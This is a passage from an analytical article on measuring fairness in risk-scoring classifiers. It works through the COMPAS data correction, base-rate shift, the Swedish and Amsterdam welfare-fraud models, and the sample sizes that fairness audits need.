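ProPublica's file on reoffending of any kind wrongly includes 998 people, all of them reoffenders, because of a processing mistake that Barenstein reported. Correcting the mistake changes the base rate but barely changes how COMPAS sorts people, so comparing the two versions of the file shows how class balance alone affects predictive values.

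### How the file gained 998 reoffenders

The journalists collected criminal records up to about April 1, 2016, so they could follow a defendant for two full years only if COMPAS had scored that person by April 1, 2014. Among people scored later, they dropped those who had not reoffended but kept those who had. As a result, the file had 3,251 reoffenders among 7,214 people, 44% more reoffenders than it should have.

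Barenstein removed everyone scored after the cutoff date, and the base rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. A cutoff in mid-January 2014 gives 36.3%, so the exact date matters little. The table shows each rate, in percent, before and after the correction, calculated from Barenstein's counts. The gap is the Black rate minus the white rate, in percentage points.

| | All defendants | Black | White | Gap |
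|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1 → 36.2 | 51.4 → 42.8 | 39.4 → 30.2 | 12.1 → 12.6 |
| PPV | 61.4 → 52.4 | 63.0 → 54.6 | 59.1 → 48.6 | 3.8 → 6.0 |
| NPV | 68.8 → 76.1 | 65.0 → 72.5 | 71.2 → 78.4 | −6.1 → −5.9 |
| FPR | 32.3 → 32.3 | 44.8 → 44.8 | 23.5 → 23.5 | 21.4 → 21.4 |
| FNR | 37.4 → 37.3 | 28.0 → 27.9 | 47.7 → 48.8 | −19.7 → −20.9 |
| Accuracy | 65.4 → 65.8 | 63.8 → 62.4 | 67.0 → 68.9 | −3.2 → −6.5 |
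| Share flagged | 46.0 → 43.3 | 58.8 → 56.5 | 34.8 → 31.8 | 24.0 → 24.7 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, COMPAS passes predictive parity in ProPublica's file and fails it in the corrected one, although the scores are the same in both. In the corrected file, just over half of the flagged white defendants did not reoffend within two years, so a flag is weaker evidence of reoffending than it seemed. Northpointe and Flores et al. both based their arguments on ProPublica's data without noticing the error, so both sides of the dispute used PPVs that were too high.

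The new failure is not conclusive. The corrected file has only 679 flagged white defendants, and the 95% confidence interval for the PPV gap runs from about 2 to 10 points.

### Why some rates moved and others did not

The FPR could not move, because the correction left all 3,963 non-reoffenders in place with the same scores.

The correction removed almost a third of the reoffenders, but the FNR barely changed because those removed had similar scores to those who remained. COMPAS had flagged 62% of the removed reoffenders and 63% of the rest. The gap was wider among white reoffenders, at 54% and 51%, so the white FNR rose by a point.

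The correction removed only reoffenders, 623 whom COMPAS had flagged and 375 whom it had not. Removing the first group lowered PPV, and removing the second raised NPV.

The general fall in the base rate explains very little of why the PPV gap widened. If Barenstein's cutoff had removed the same share of reoffenders from each group (31%) and left the error rates unchanged, the gap would have grown only from 3.8 to 4.0 points. But the cutoff removed 33% of white reoffenders and 29% of Black ones. With the original error rates, those unequal cuts would have produced a gap of 5.5 points, and the small rise in the white FNR accounts for the rest of the increase. The difference between 33% and 29% amounts to about 40 white defendants, so whether a tool passes a fairness test can depend on a small number of people.

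Barenstein lists accuracy among the measures that the error hardly affected. Each group's accuracy did change by less than two points, but the gap between the groups doubled and now exceeds the tolerance. Accuracy is an average of the TPR and the TNR, weighted by the number of people in each class. COMPAS correctly classifies 72% of Black reoffenders but only 55% of Black non-reoffenders, so its accuracy for Black defendants falls when reoffenders become a smaller share of the group. Its accuracy for white defendants rises because it correctly classifies roughly half of reoffenders and 77% of non-reoffenders.

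### Where it falls short of a natural experiment

The comparison holds a lot constant, including the tool, the county, the threshold and every non-reoffender, so it is about as close to a natural experiment on class balance as public data are likely to offer. But the 998 people disappeared from the file without anyone's behavior changing, whereas when reoffending really falls, people who would have reoffended become non-reoffenders and keep their scores.

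If the 998 had stayed in the file with the same scores but had not reoffended, COMPAS would have wrongly flagged 1,905 of 4,961 non-reoffenders instead of 1,282 of 3,963, and the FPR would have risen from 32.3% to 38.4%. The FPR stayed the same in the corrected file because the correction removed only reoffenders, and the FPR is calculated from non-reoffenders. Its stability therefore doesn't show that COMPAS would keep the same FPR in a county with less crime.

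### The assumption behind prior probability shift

In February 2026, Asiaee and Aryan worked out what happens to fairness measures when base rates change but error rates do not. In their example, a hospital's model satisfies equalized odds when it is trained in 2019, meaning that TPRs and FPRs are equal across groups. By 2023, the disease has become much more common in one group, and the hospital needs to know which fairness properties it can still rely on.

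Their answer depends on an assumption that they call group-conditional prior probability shift. Write X for the features that the model uses, Y for the outcome and A for the group. The assumption is that

P(X | Y, A) is the same before and after,

while the base rate P(Y = 1 | A) may change by a different amount in each group. In the hospital, sick women in 2023 would have the same mix of symptoms and test results as sick women in 2019, and likewise for healthy women, sick men and healthy men. Only the proportions of sick and healthy people would differ. Barenstein's correction comes close to meeting this condition, since the non-reoffenders are identical in the two files and the reoffenders have similar scores.

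If the features of sick women have the same distribution as before, their scores do too, because the model calculates the score from the features. The same share of sick women is then above any given threshold, so the TPR is unchanged. The same reasoning applies to the FPR. Any gap in error rates between groups is therefore the same in 2023 as in 2019, and a model that satisfied equalized odds still does.

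Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, had already listed this condition for the stability of equalized odds, citing earlier work. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) considers a different kind of change, in the mix of groups among the positives and among the negatives. It shows that a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly when its overall TPR and FPR stay constant under every such change. For example, if a classifier's TPR is 0.8 for both women and men, its overall TPR is 0.8 whatever share of the positives are women.

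### When predictive parity survives

PPV can change when only the base rate changes, because the base rate is part of its formula. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier can satisfy predictive parity both before and after a shift only if the two groups have equal likelihood ratios or the base rates satisfy a "nonlinear constraint".

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives a simpler condition. The assumption holds each group's likelihood ratio fixed, so the odds that a flag is correct change by the same factor as the base-rate odds. PPVs that are equal before the shift stay equal only if that factor is the same in both groups, whether or not the groups' likelihood ratios are equal. Negative predictive parity is preserved under the same condition.

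Predictive parity can be lost even if the base rate changes by the same number of percentage points in both groups. In the third insurance example, fraud rates of 10% and 20% gave both groups a PPV of 0.471. If fraud became ten points more common in each group and the error rates stayed the same, the PPVs would be 0.667 and 0.604, a gap of 0.063. When the outcome is rare in both groups, keeping parity requires roughly the same percentage change in each base rate, such as a doubling.

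### What the experiments test

Asiaee and Aryan checked these results on artificial data with two groups. They varied the base rates from 0.1 in the first group and 0.7 in the second to 0.7 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The equalized-odds gap, which they measured as the sum of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps, stayed at about 0.03. The statistical parity gap ranged from near zero to more than 0.2, and the PPV gap followed the curve that Bayes' rule predicts.

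Asiaee and Aryan report an exact PPV gap for one shift, in which base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 in the training data become 0.5 and 0.3 in use. Without any adjustment, the PPV gap after the shift was 0.144 and the equalized-odds gap was 0.029. Because the two groups exchanged base rates, the PPV gap would have been just as large before the shift, but in the other group's favor, if their error rates were exactly equal. The 0.144 therefore does not measure the amount of drift. They measure only the size of the gap, which hides this reversal.

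To estimate roughly how much PPV can differ between the groups, we can assume a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.17 in both, since the classifier was right about 83% of the time. The PPV gap would then be zero if the groups' base rates were equal, 0.15 if they were 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.57 if they were 0.1 and 0.7.

Adjusting the thresholds after the shift so that the classifier flagged similar shares of both groups reduced the statistical parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020. But it also raised the PPV gap to 0.229 and the equalized-odds gap to about 0.15.

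None of these experiments tests the assumption. Asiaee and Aryan generated the artificial data to satisfy it, and they resampled the real census records within each sex and income class, which preserves the features in each class by design. They also name COMPAS as a dataset but report no results for it. The experiments confirm the algebra but don't test whether base rates change in this way outside a simulation.

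### How realistic is the assumption?

Whether the base rate can plausibly change on its own depends largely on whether the outcome causes the features or the features cause the outcome. A disease causes symptoms, so an outbreak could plausibly create more patients with the usual symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that in weather, by contrast, today's atmospheric conditions lead to tomorrow's rain, and calls a change in the base rate alone "incoherent" in that setting. Rain becomes more common because the conditions change, so there is no reason to expect rainy days to follow the same conditions as before.

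Reoffending looks more like the weather, because age and criminal record come before any new offense and probably help cause it or share causes with it. Asiaee and Aryan therefore seem optimistic in listing recidivism, alongside diagnosis and credit, among the settings that suit their assumption. If a jobs program persuaded many high-risk defendants not to reoffend, the non-reoffenders would include more people with high scores, and the FPR would rise as it did when the 998 changed class.

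Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) come close to a direct test in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*. They followed 1,057 people from Chicago and trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who grew up as arrests were falling steeply. A simple model overpredicted the younger group's chance of arrest by about 89%.

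A pure fall in the base rate would cause overprediction, but under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption it should change only the intercept of a logistic regression within each group, not the weights on the risk factors. Montana and colleagues found that several weights changed too. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower chance of arrest in the older group and a higher one in the younger. The simple model also ranked people less accurately, with its AUC falling from 0.726 to 0.669, though a model with 35 features lost much less (0.730 to 0.712).

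This is fairly strong evidence against the assumption for arrests, with some reservations. The regressions pooled racial groups, but the assumption concerns each group separately, and the AUC of a mixed population can change when the groups' base rates change by different amounts. The participants were also a sample of the general population, so the results may not apply to defendants.

The assumption can also fail in medicine, which ought to be the easier case. Schrouff and colleagues tested a model that identifies skin conditions, trained on photographs of patients in two US states. Its accuracy differed by only about 1 percentage point between age groups in those states, but by as much as nearly 13 points among patients in Colombia. How common each condition was differed in Colombia, but so did the images of patients of the same age and sex with the same condition, which the assumption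 rules out.

In a second test, they adjusted a model that predicts long stays in intensive care so that it satisfied equalized odds across age groups in general units, where the gap fell almost to zero. In specialized cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.16, so a hospital that relied on the guarantee would have widened the gap. Moving a model between such different units is a harsher test than using it in one place for several years, and the patients differed in much more than their base rates.

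In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied the more common situation, in which an institution keeps using the same model. They trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and tracked them until 2023, over about 1.6 million further cases. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%, while deaths and pneumonia stayed at about 1% and 2%. The TNR drifted for both women and men in all three models, and the gap between the sexes widened. If only base rates had changed, the TNR for each sex would have stayed constant.

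When predictive values change after deployment, an auditor therefore cannot assume that base rates are responsible, and needs new outcome data to check the TPR and FPR. NPV would be a particularly poor warning sign here because the outcomes are so rare. When Davis and colleagues first tested the pneumonia model, its TPR was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men, but the NPV gap was only 0.1 points.

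## Welfare-fraud models: predictive values when few outcomes are known

A welfare agency usually learns that a claim was wrong only by investigating it, and if the agency uses a model, the scores largely determine which claims it investigates. Auditors of such models therefore have many outcomes for flagged people and few or none for everyone else, whereas a hospital eventually learns which patients died, whatever its model predicted. The missing outcomes affected audits of a system that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used on claims by parents of sick children and of one that Amsterdam tested on welfare applications.

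PPV needs only the outcomes of flagged people. NPV, TPR and FPR also depend on how many positives the model missed, so an auditor needs outcomes for a random sample of unflagged people, or of applicants in general. Suppose that such a sample gives the base rate π, and that the model flagged a share f of all applicants. True positives are then a share f·PPV of all applicants and false positives a share f·(1−PPV), which gives

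TPR = f·PPV / π

FPR = f·(1−PPV) / (1−π)

NPV = (1 − π − f·(1−PPV)) / (1−f)

### When the only data are past investigations

Many agencies have no random sample of applicants, only a file of people whom caseworkers found suspicious. Positives are much more common in such a file than among applicants overall, so predictive values calculated from the file can differ from those for all applicants.

A city has two groups of 10,000 applicants, A and B. In each group, 500 applications (5%) contain a serious error. A new model flags 60% of these and 10% of the rest. Before the model was introduced, caseworkers investigated 350 of the 500 applications with serious errors in each group. They were more suspicious of group B, so they investigated 1,050 applications without a serious error in that group and only 350 in group A. The table shows how the model performs on all applications and on those the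 caseworkers had investigated.

| | All applicants, either group | Investigated, A | Investigated, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Base rate | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| True positives | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| False positives | 950 | 35 | 105 |
| False negatives | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| True negatives | 8,550 | 315 | 945 |
| PPV | 24.0% | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| NPV | 97.7% | 69.2% | 87.1% |

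The model treats the two groups identically, so both parities hold exactly among all applicants. In the investigation file, the PPV gap is 19 points and the NPV gap is 18 points in the other direction, and both come entirely from the caseworkers' suspicion of group B. The file also makes the flags look far more reliable than they are, since most are correct there but about three in four would be wrong in use.

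The TPR and FPR are the same in every column only because the example assumes that, among faulty applications and among the rest, caseworkers' choices were unrelated to the model's scores. Real caseworkers probably look for some of the warning signs that the model uses. The honest people they investigate would then tend to have higher scores than other honest people, and the file would overstate the FPR as well.

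### Sweden: a common outcome and very few flags

The Swedish model scored claims for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analyzed the model using data from ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency. In 2018 ISF concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected this finding.

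According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The agency picked 1,047 of them at random and 5,082 with the model. A positive is someone whose application contained a mistake, whether deliberate or not.

Positives were not rare. Arnek and Lovén (2018), in *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning*, the agency's own report on incorrect payments, counted mistakes in 34% of randomly checked applications. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a mistake:

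| Definition of a positive | Share of random sample | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any incorrect information | 34% (359 of 1,065) | Arnek and Lovén |
| Would have caused an incorrect payment | 27% (269 of 1,013) | Arnek and Lovén |
| Would have caused at least one day's incorrect payment | 23% (229 of 1,013) | Arnek and Lovén |
| Two or more incorrect days, which the agency counted as fraud | about 5% | Calculated from Lighthouse Reports |
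| Four or more incorrect days | about 1% | Calculated from Lighthouse Reports |

The same model could therefore be predicting a common or a rare outcome. The recorded share of faulty applications also rose from 10% in 2014 to 35% in 2015. Arnek and Lovén attribute this mainly to a change in how staff judged and recorded errors, with even the smallest errors registered from 2015. An auditor who compared PPVs across those years would probably have seen a large improvement that had little to do with the model.

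Of the 7,401 people whom the agency checked because of their risk scores in 2017, 64% had made a mistake. That is nearly twice the 34% rate in the random sample, and the agency defended the model as more accurate than random selection. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the 64% is a share of people, the 34% is a share of applications, and the agency checked several applications from some of the flagged people. If 34% of applications are faulty and mistakes are independent, two random applications from the same person will include at least one mistake 56% of the time.

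Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to estimate how many positives the model had missed among 977,730 applicants. With a PPV of 64% and a base rate of 34%, the formulas above give rough figures for the model as a whole. It flagged 0.5% of applicants, with a TPR of about 1%, an FPR of about 0.3%, and an NPV of 66.4%. Among all applicants, flagged or not, an estimated 66.3% were free of mistakes.

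NPV is uninformative here because the model flagged so few people that the base rate among the rest was almost the same as among everyone scored. The NPV gap between two groups is therefore almost exactly the difference between their base rates. Even a perfect model with the same number of flags would have had an NPV of only 66.6%. The bound on the NPV gap does not explain why NPV is uninformative, since the bound is loose when a third of people are positive.

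The random sample contained about 460 men and 587 women, so the gap between their base rates has a margin of error of roughly six points. Lighthouse Reports found that women did not make more mistakes than men, but the sample is too small to establish that the NPV gap is within a tolerance of five points. Rare outcomes would make the gap harder to measure, because if only 1% of applications were faulty, a random sample of 1,047 people would contain about ten positives.

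### Where the Swedish measures disagreed

Lighthouse Reports published its results as ratios between groups. A ratio above 1 means that the first group's rate was higher:

| Comparison | Share flagged | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

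The FPR was higher for the first group in every row. In the last three rows, PPV was also higher for the first group, so the model would seem less reliable for people with a Swedish background, a degree or a higher income if judged only by predictive parity. Lighthouse Reports describes these groups as disadvantaged on this measure.

The ratios are consistent only if mistakes were more common among people with a foreign background. With an overall PPV of 64%, they imply base rates of very roughly 45% for that group and 30% for others. The higher base rate raised the group's PPV even though the model wrongly flagged its members more often. But a base rate 1.5 times as high does not explain why the model flagged them nearly 2.5 times as often. Lighthouse Reports reached the same conclusion with a test of "equal burden", which compares each group's share of mistakes in the random sample with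 its share of flags.

Women and men made mistakes about equally often, so base rates cannot explain the difference between them. Women who had made a mistake were about 1.4 times as likely to be flagged as men who had (the flag ratio divided by men's advantage in PPV, 1.5/1.08). Among people who had made no mistake, women were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as men. The PPV ratio of 0.93 looks mild because it reflects only how 1.4 compares with 1.7, not how heavily the model flags each group overall.

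This case also shows a weakness of measuring gaps as differences. By the same rough figures, the FPR was about 0.35% for women and 0.20% for men. Because the model flagged so few people, this gap of 0.15 percentage points would fall within any ordinary tolerance, as would the gaps in TPR and in the share flagged. The PPV gap was about 5 points between women and men, right at the tolerance used here, and 11 to 13 points between people of foreign and Swedish background. When flags are this rare, ratios are better than differences for comparing error rates.

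### The agency's own fairness test

The agency had designed a two-step procedure for checking equal treatment. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, a version of predictive parity that compares the group's share of flagged people with its share of correct flags. If these differ by more than 10 points, the group fails again and the agency's lawyers review the result.

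Lighthouse Reports applied both steps to the 2017 data. The group with higher education failed the first step because its share had halved, but every group passed the second, so the model would have needed no changes.

The second step is very lenient. Suppose two groups each make up half of the flagged people, with PPVs of 72% and 48%. Their shares of the correct flags are then 60% and 40%. Each differs from the group's 50% share of flagged people by exactly 10 points, so both groups pass. A small group may pass however low its PPV is. If a group makes up 10% of flagged people and all of its flags are wrong, its share of correct flags is 0%, which is still a difference of only 10 points.

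The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. Its head of analytics, Anders Viseth, told them that the agency did not consider being selected a disadvantage. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*, the agency added that anyone entitled to benefits would receive them whether or not the system had flagged their application. That addresses the charge of wrongful refusal, but not the complaint that investigations are intrusive and delay payments that families need. If being investigated is itself a burden, the FPR matters even when every final decision is correct.

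In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), that cited the Lighthouse investigation. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY then closed the case in *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to check whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because it now receives absence data from employers.

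The figures describe 2017, and the agency refused to release later ones. The data came as five separate files that nobody can merge, so nobody can use them to check how the model treated women with a foreign background, for example. The agency also didn't release the model's inputs, which might have explained why the model flagged women more often.

### Amsterdam: an audit with too many positives

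Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over from the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A positive was an application that staff judged "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was subjective.

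The training data had the same problem as the invented investigation file. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were positive, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the real population. A council representing welfare recipients estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The 7% and 3% figures are roughly consistent, since a city official said that more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing.

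For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives four rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants: the share flagged, the false discovery rate (1−PPV), the FPR, and the false positive share, which is false positives divided by the number of applicants in the group. The other audit figures in the table are recomputed from these. The last three columns apply the same TPR and FPR to a population in which 7% of each group is positive. The 7% is an assumption, because the true base rates are unknown. All figures are percentages, and each gap is the Dutch rate minus the non-Dutch rate.

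| | Audit, Dutch | Audit, non-Dutch | Gap | At 7%, Dutch | At 7%, non-Dutch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47.0 | 59.7 | −12.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| PPV | 60.4 | 66.7 | −6.3 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| NPV | 60.0 | 48.2 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 94.8 | −0.2 |
| TPR | 44.4 | 59.2 | −14.8 | 44.4 | 59.2 | −14.8 |
| FPR | 25.9 | 43.9 | −18.0 | 25.9 | 43.9 | −18.0 |
| Share flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 | −18.5 | 27.2 | 45.0 | −17.8 |
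| Accuracy | 60.2 | 58.0 | 2.2 | 72.1 | 56.3 | 15.7 |
| False positive share | 13.7 | 17.7 | −4.0 | 24.0 | 40.8 | −16.8 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the model fails both predictive parity and negative predictive parity in the audit data. At a base rate of 7% it passes both, although the FPR gap is still 18 points. A flag was weaker evidence against a non-Dutch applicant, multiplying the odds of being positive by only 1.35, compared with 1.72 for a Dutch applicant, so PPV is higher for Dutch applicants at the 7% base rate. In the audit data, PPV was higher for non-Dutch applicants because a larger share of them were positive.

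That higher base rate may not reflect how applicants behaved. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they wrongly investigated Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. If the audit data came from the caseworkers' own investigations, those wrongful investigations would have added Dutch negatives and lowered the Dutch base rate, just as suspicion of group B lowered that group's base rate in the invented example.

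The projection to 7% assumes that error rates would be the same among ordinary applicants as among the people in the audit, who were probably unusual. It therefore doesn't show how Smart Check would have performed, but it does show how much the conclusion depends on the base rate.

### The city's choice of measure

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

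This measure also depends on the base rate, though its aim is reasonable. The false positive share is the FPR multiplied by the share of actual negatives. In the audit data, non-Dutch applicants had the higher FPR but a smaller share of negatives, so the gap in false positive share was only 4 points. At a base rate of 7%, nearly everyone is negative and the gap would be almost 17 points. The audit could therefore make the burden of false positives look much more even than it would be in use.

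The city then reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy applicants, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse among the other applicants. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were nearly equal, but the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially. One likely reason is that lower scores for non-Dutch applicants left only the strongest cases above the threshold. Flags in that group were already correct more often, so removing the weaker ones would widen the PPV gap.

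As with COMPAS, different base rates rule out exact equality on PPV and both error rates, but narrowing the gap on one measure need not widen it on another. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed whenever base rates differ. If a group has a lower base rate and a higher FPR, reducing its FPR also raises its PPV towards the other group's. Amsterdam faced a trade-off because the group with the higher FPR also had the higher PPV.

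### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model over a few months in 2023. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The false positive share was higher for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants, and 22% higher for women than for men. With the original model, it had been higher for non-Dutch applicants and for men.

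Smart Check flagged too many applicants because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for scores learned from data in which about half of the cases were positive. If 7% of applicants are positive, and those applicants otherwise resemble the positives in the training data, a score of 0.56 means about a 9% chance of being positive. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and says that raising it could easily have fixed the problem.

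The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was used on ordinary applicants, the mix of applicants may have changed, or the difference may be partly due to chance. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

NPV from the pilot would have been unreliable as well. *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, explains that unflagged applications went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them for investigation. Any positive that both the model and the staff missed would therefore count as a true negative and inflate the measured NPV.

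The alderman responsible for social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, who in the city's own test had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city could not compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications because the model had replaced them during the pilot.

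## The advice to use accuracy equality or statistical parity instead

An auditor who finds predictive values too dependent on the data could use another measure, as Brzezinski and colleagues recommend when one class is rare. They recommend predictive parity and negative predictive parity mainly for data in which both the classes and the groups are fairly balanced. Under imbalance, they consider accuracy equality and statistical parity the most reliable. They also prefer predictive equality to equal opportunity when positives are rare, and equal opportunity when negatives are rare.

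### The case for the advice

Suppose an auditor tests a fraud classifier on 1,000 customers in each of two groups, and 1% of each group are fraudsters. The gaps in accuracy and in the share flagged can change in steps of 0.001 at any base rate. But with only ten fraudsters per group, the TPR gap can change only in steps of 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.05, the classifier therefore passes equal opportunity only if it catches the same number of fraudsters in each group. If its true TPR were 0.8 in both groups, it would pass in only 22% of samples, and in the other 78% the auditor would report a violation due to chance.

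Accuracy and the share flagged can also be computed for any group that has members, while TPR is undefined for a group without fraudsters. The chance that the gap in either measure is exactly zero hardly depends on the base rate, which makes gaps easier to compare between balanced and imbalanced datasets. For predictive parity, that chance rose more than tenfold in the count of possible results as positives became rare.

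An auditor can also measure statistical parity without knowing anyone's actual outcome, which matters for systems like the Swedish and Dutch welfare models. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, report that many legal and professional frameworks use it for this reason. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires comparing a group's share of the people a risk profile selects with its share of the population. Bargh et al. prove that this is equivalent to testing statistical parity.

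### A classifier that passes every recommended test

The insurer's classifier from Example 1 shows what these measures can miss. These are its rates when 1% of customers in each group are fraudsters:

| Measure | Rate it compares | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equality | Share of correct predictions | 0.899 | 0.896 | 0.003 |
| Statistical parity | Share flagged | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.003 |
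| Predictive equality | FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, the classifier passes all three measures that the advice favors for rare positives. It also passes both predictive parities, with gaps of 0.027 and 0.003. Only equal opportunity, which the advice discourages here, shows that a fraudster in group B is two and a half times as likely to go undetected as one in group A.

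The reason is how much weight each measure gives to the rare class. When both groups have the same base rate π,

flag-rate gap = π × (TPR gap) + (1−π) × (FPR gap)

accuracy gap = π × (TPR gap) − (1−π) × (FPR gap)

At a base rate of 1%, the TPR gap has a weight of 0.01 and the FPR gap a weight of 0.99 in both accuracy equality and statistical parity. If the classifier caught every fraudster in A and none in B, with equal FPRs, the gap on both measures would still be only 0.01. The insurer's classifier would have a gap of 0.15 on both measures if half of all customers were fraudsters, but it passes both once the base rate falls below about 17%.

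When positives are rare, accuracy equality and statistical parity are therefore close to tests of the FPR gap, which makes them useful if the main worry is wrongful flags. Grazioso and colleagues imagine a court tool that wrongly labels 10% of one group and 30% of another as high-risk. If only 1% of defendants reoffended and the TPRs were equal, accuracy and the share flagged would each differ by almost 20 percentage points. In a real example, COMPAS's violence score, accuracy differed by 15.7 points between Black and white defendants and the flag rate by 21.2 points, because the FPRs differed by 19.7 points.

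Accuracy equality and statistical parity work much worse when the main worry is missed positives. Grazioso and colleagues also imagine a disease test that detects 90% of sick patients in one group and 60% in another, so sick patients in the second group are four times as likely to go undiagnosed. If 1% of each group had the disease and the false positive rates were equal, accuracy and the share flagged would each differ between the groups by only 0.3 percentage points.

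Accuracy equality also lets opposite errors cancel, because of the minus sign in its formula, and this weakness is worst in balanced data. In another of their examples, a bank approves both male applicants and rejects both female applicants, although only one man and one woman would repay. Its accuracy is 50% for each sex. COMPAS's general score shows a similar pattern in ProPublica's original data. Its accuracy differed by only about 3 points between Black and white defendants, within the tolerance, even though it wrongly flagged a much larger share of Black non-reoffenders and missed a much larger share of white reoffenders. Statistical parity reveals the difference in both cases, with gaps of 100 points for the bank and 24 points for COMPAS.

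### Why equal opportunity can miss the difference too

The TPR gap measures the difference between the insurer's two groups directly, but 1,000 customers per group are too few to measure it well. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) gives the variance of a group's estimated TPR as TPR × (1−TPR) divided by the number of actual positives. The variance of a gap between two groups is the sum of their variances, a formula that Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, apply to statistical parity. With ten fraudsters per group, the standard error of the TPR gap is

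√(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10) = √0.041 ≈ 0.20

If the auditor observed a gap of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.70. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would give a significant result in only about 13% of samples. In about 11% of samples, the classifier would catch at least as many fraudsters in B as in A.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the effective sample size for comparing true positive rates is the number of positives in the smaller group, not the number of people. They audited models on synthetic patient data, grouping the patients in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance. The number of significant results had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the gap in error rates. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap that the data could reliably detect.

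To see how many positives the auditor needs, suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The true gap must then be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so in 80% of samples. With m positives in each group, this means

0.30 = 2.8 × √(0.41/m), so m ≈ 36

At a base rate of 1%, she would need about 3,600 customers in each group to find 36 fraudsters. A standard correction for small counts raises the number of fraudsters to about 45. Smaller gaps require far more data:

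| TPRs in the two groups | TPR gap | Positives needed per group | People per group at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.30 | 36 | 3,600 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 79 | 7,900 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.10 | 291 | 29,100 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 0.05 | 1,091 | 109,100 |

The auditor might not have to test so many people, because the TPR depends only on actual positives. She could run the classifier on 36 known fraudsters from each group, provided they resembled the fraudsters nobody had caught.

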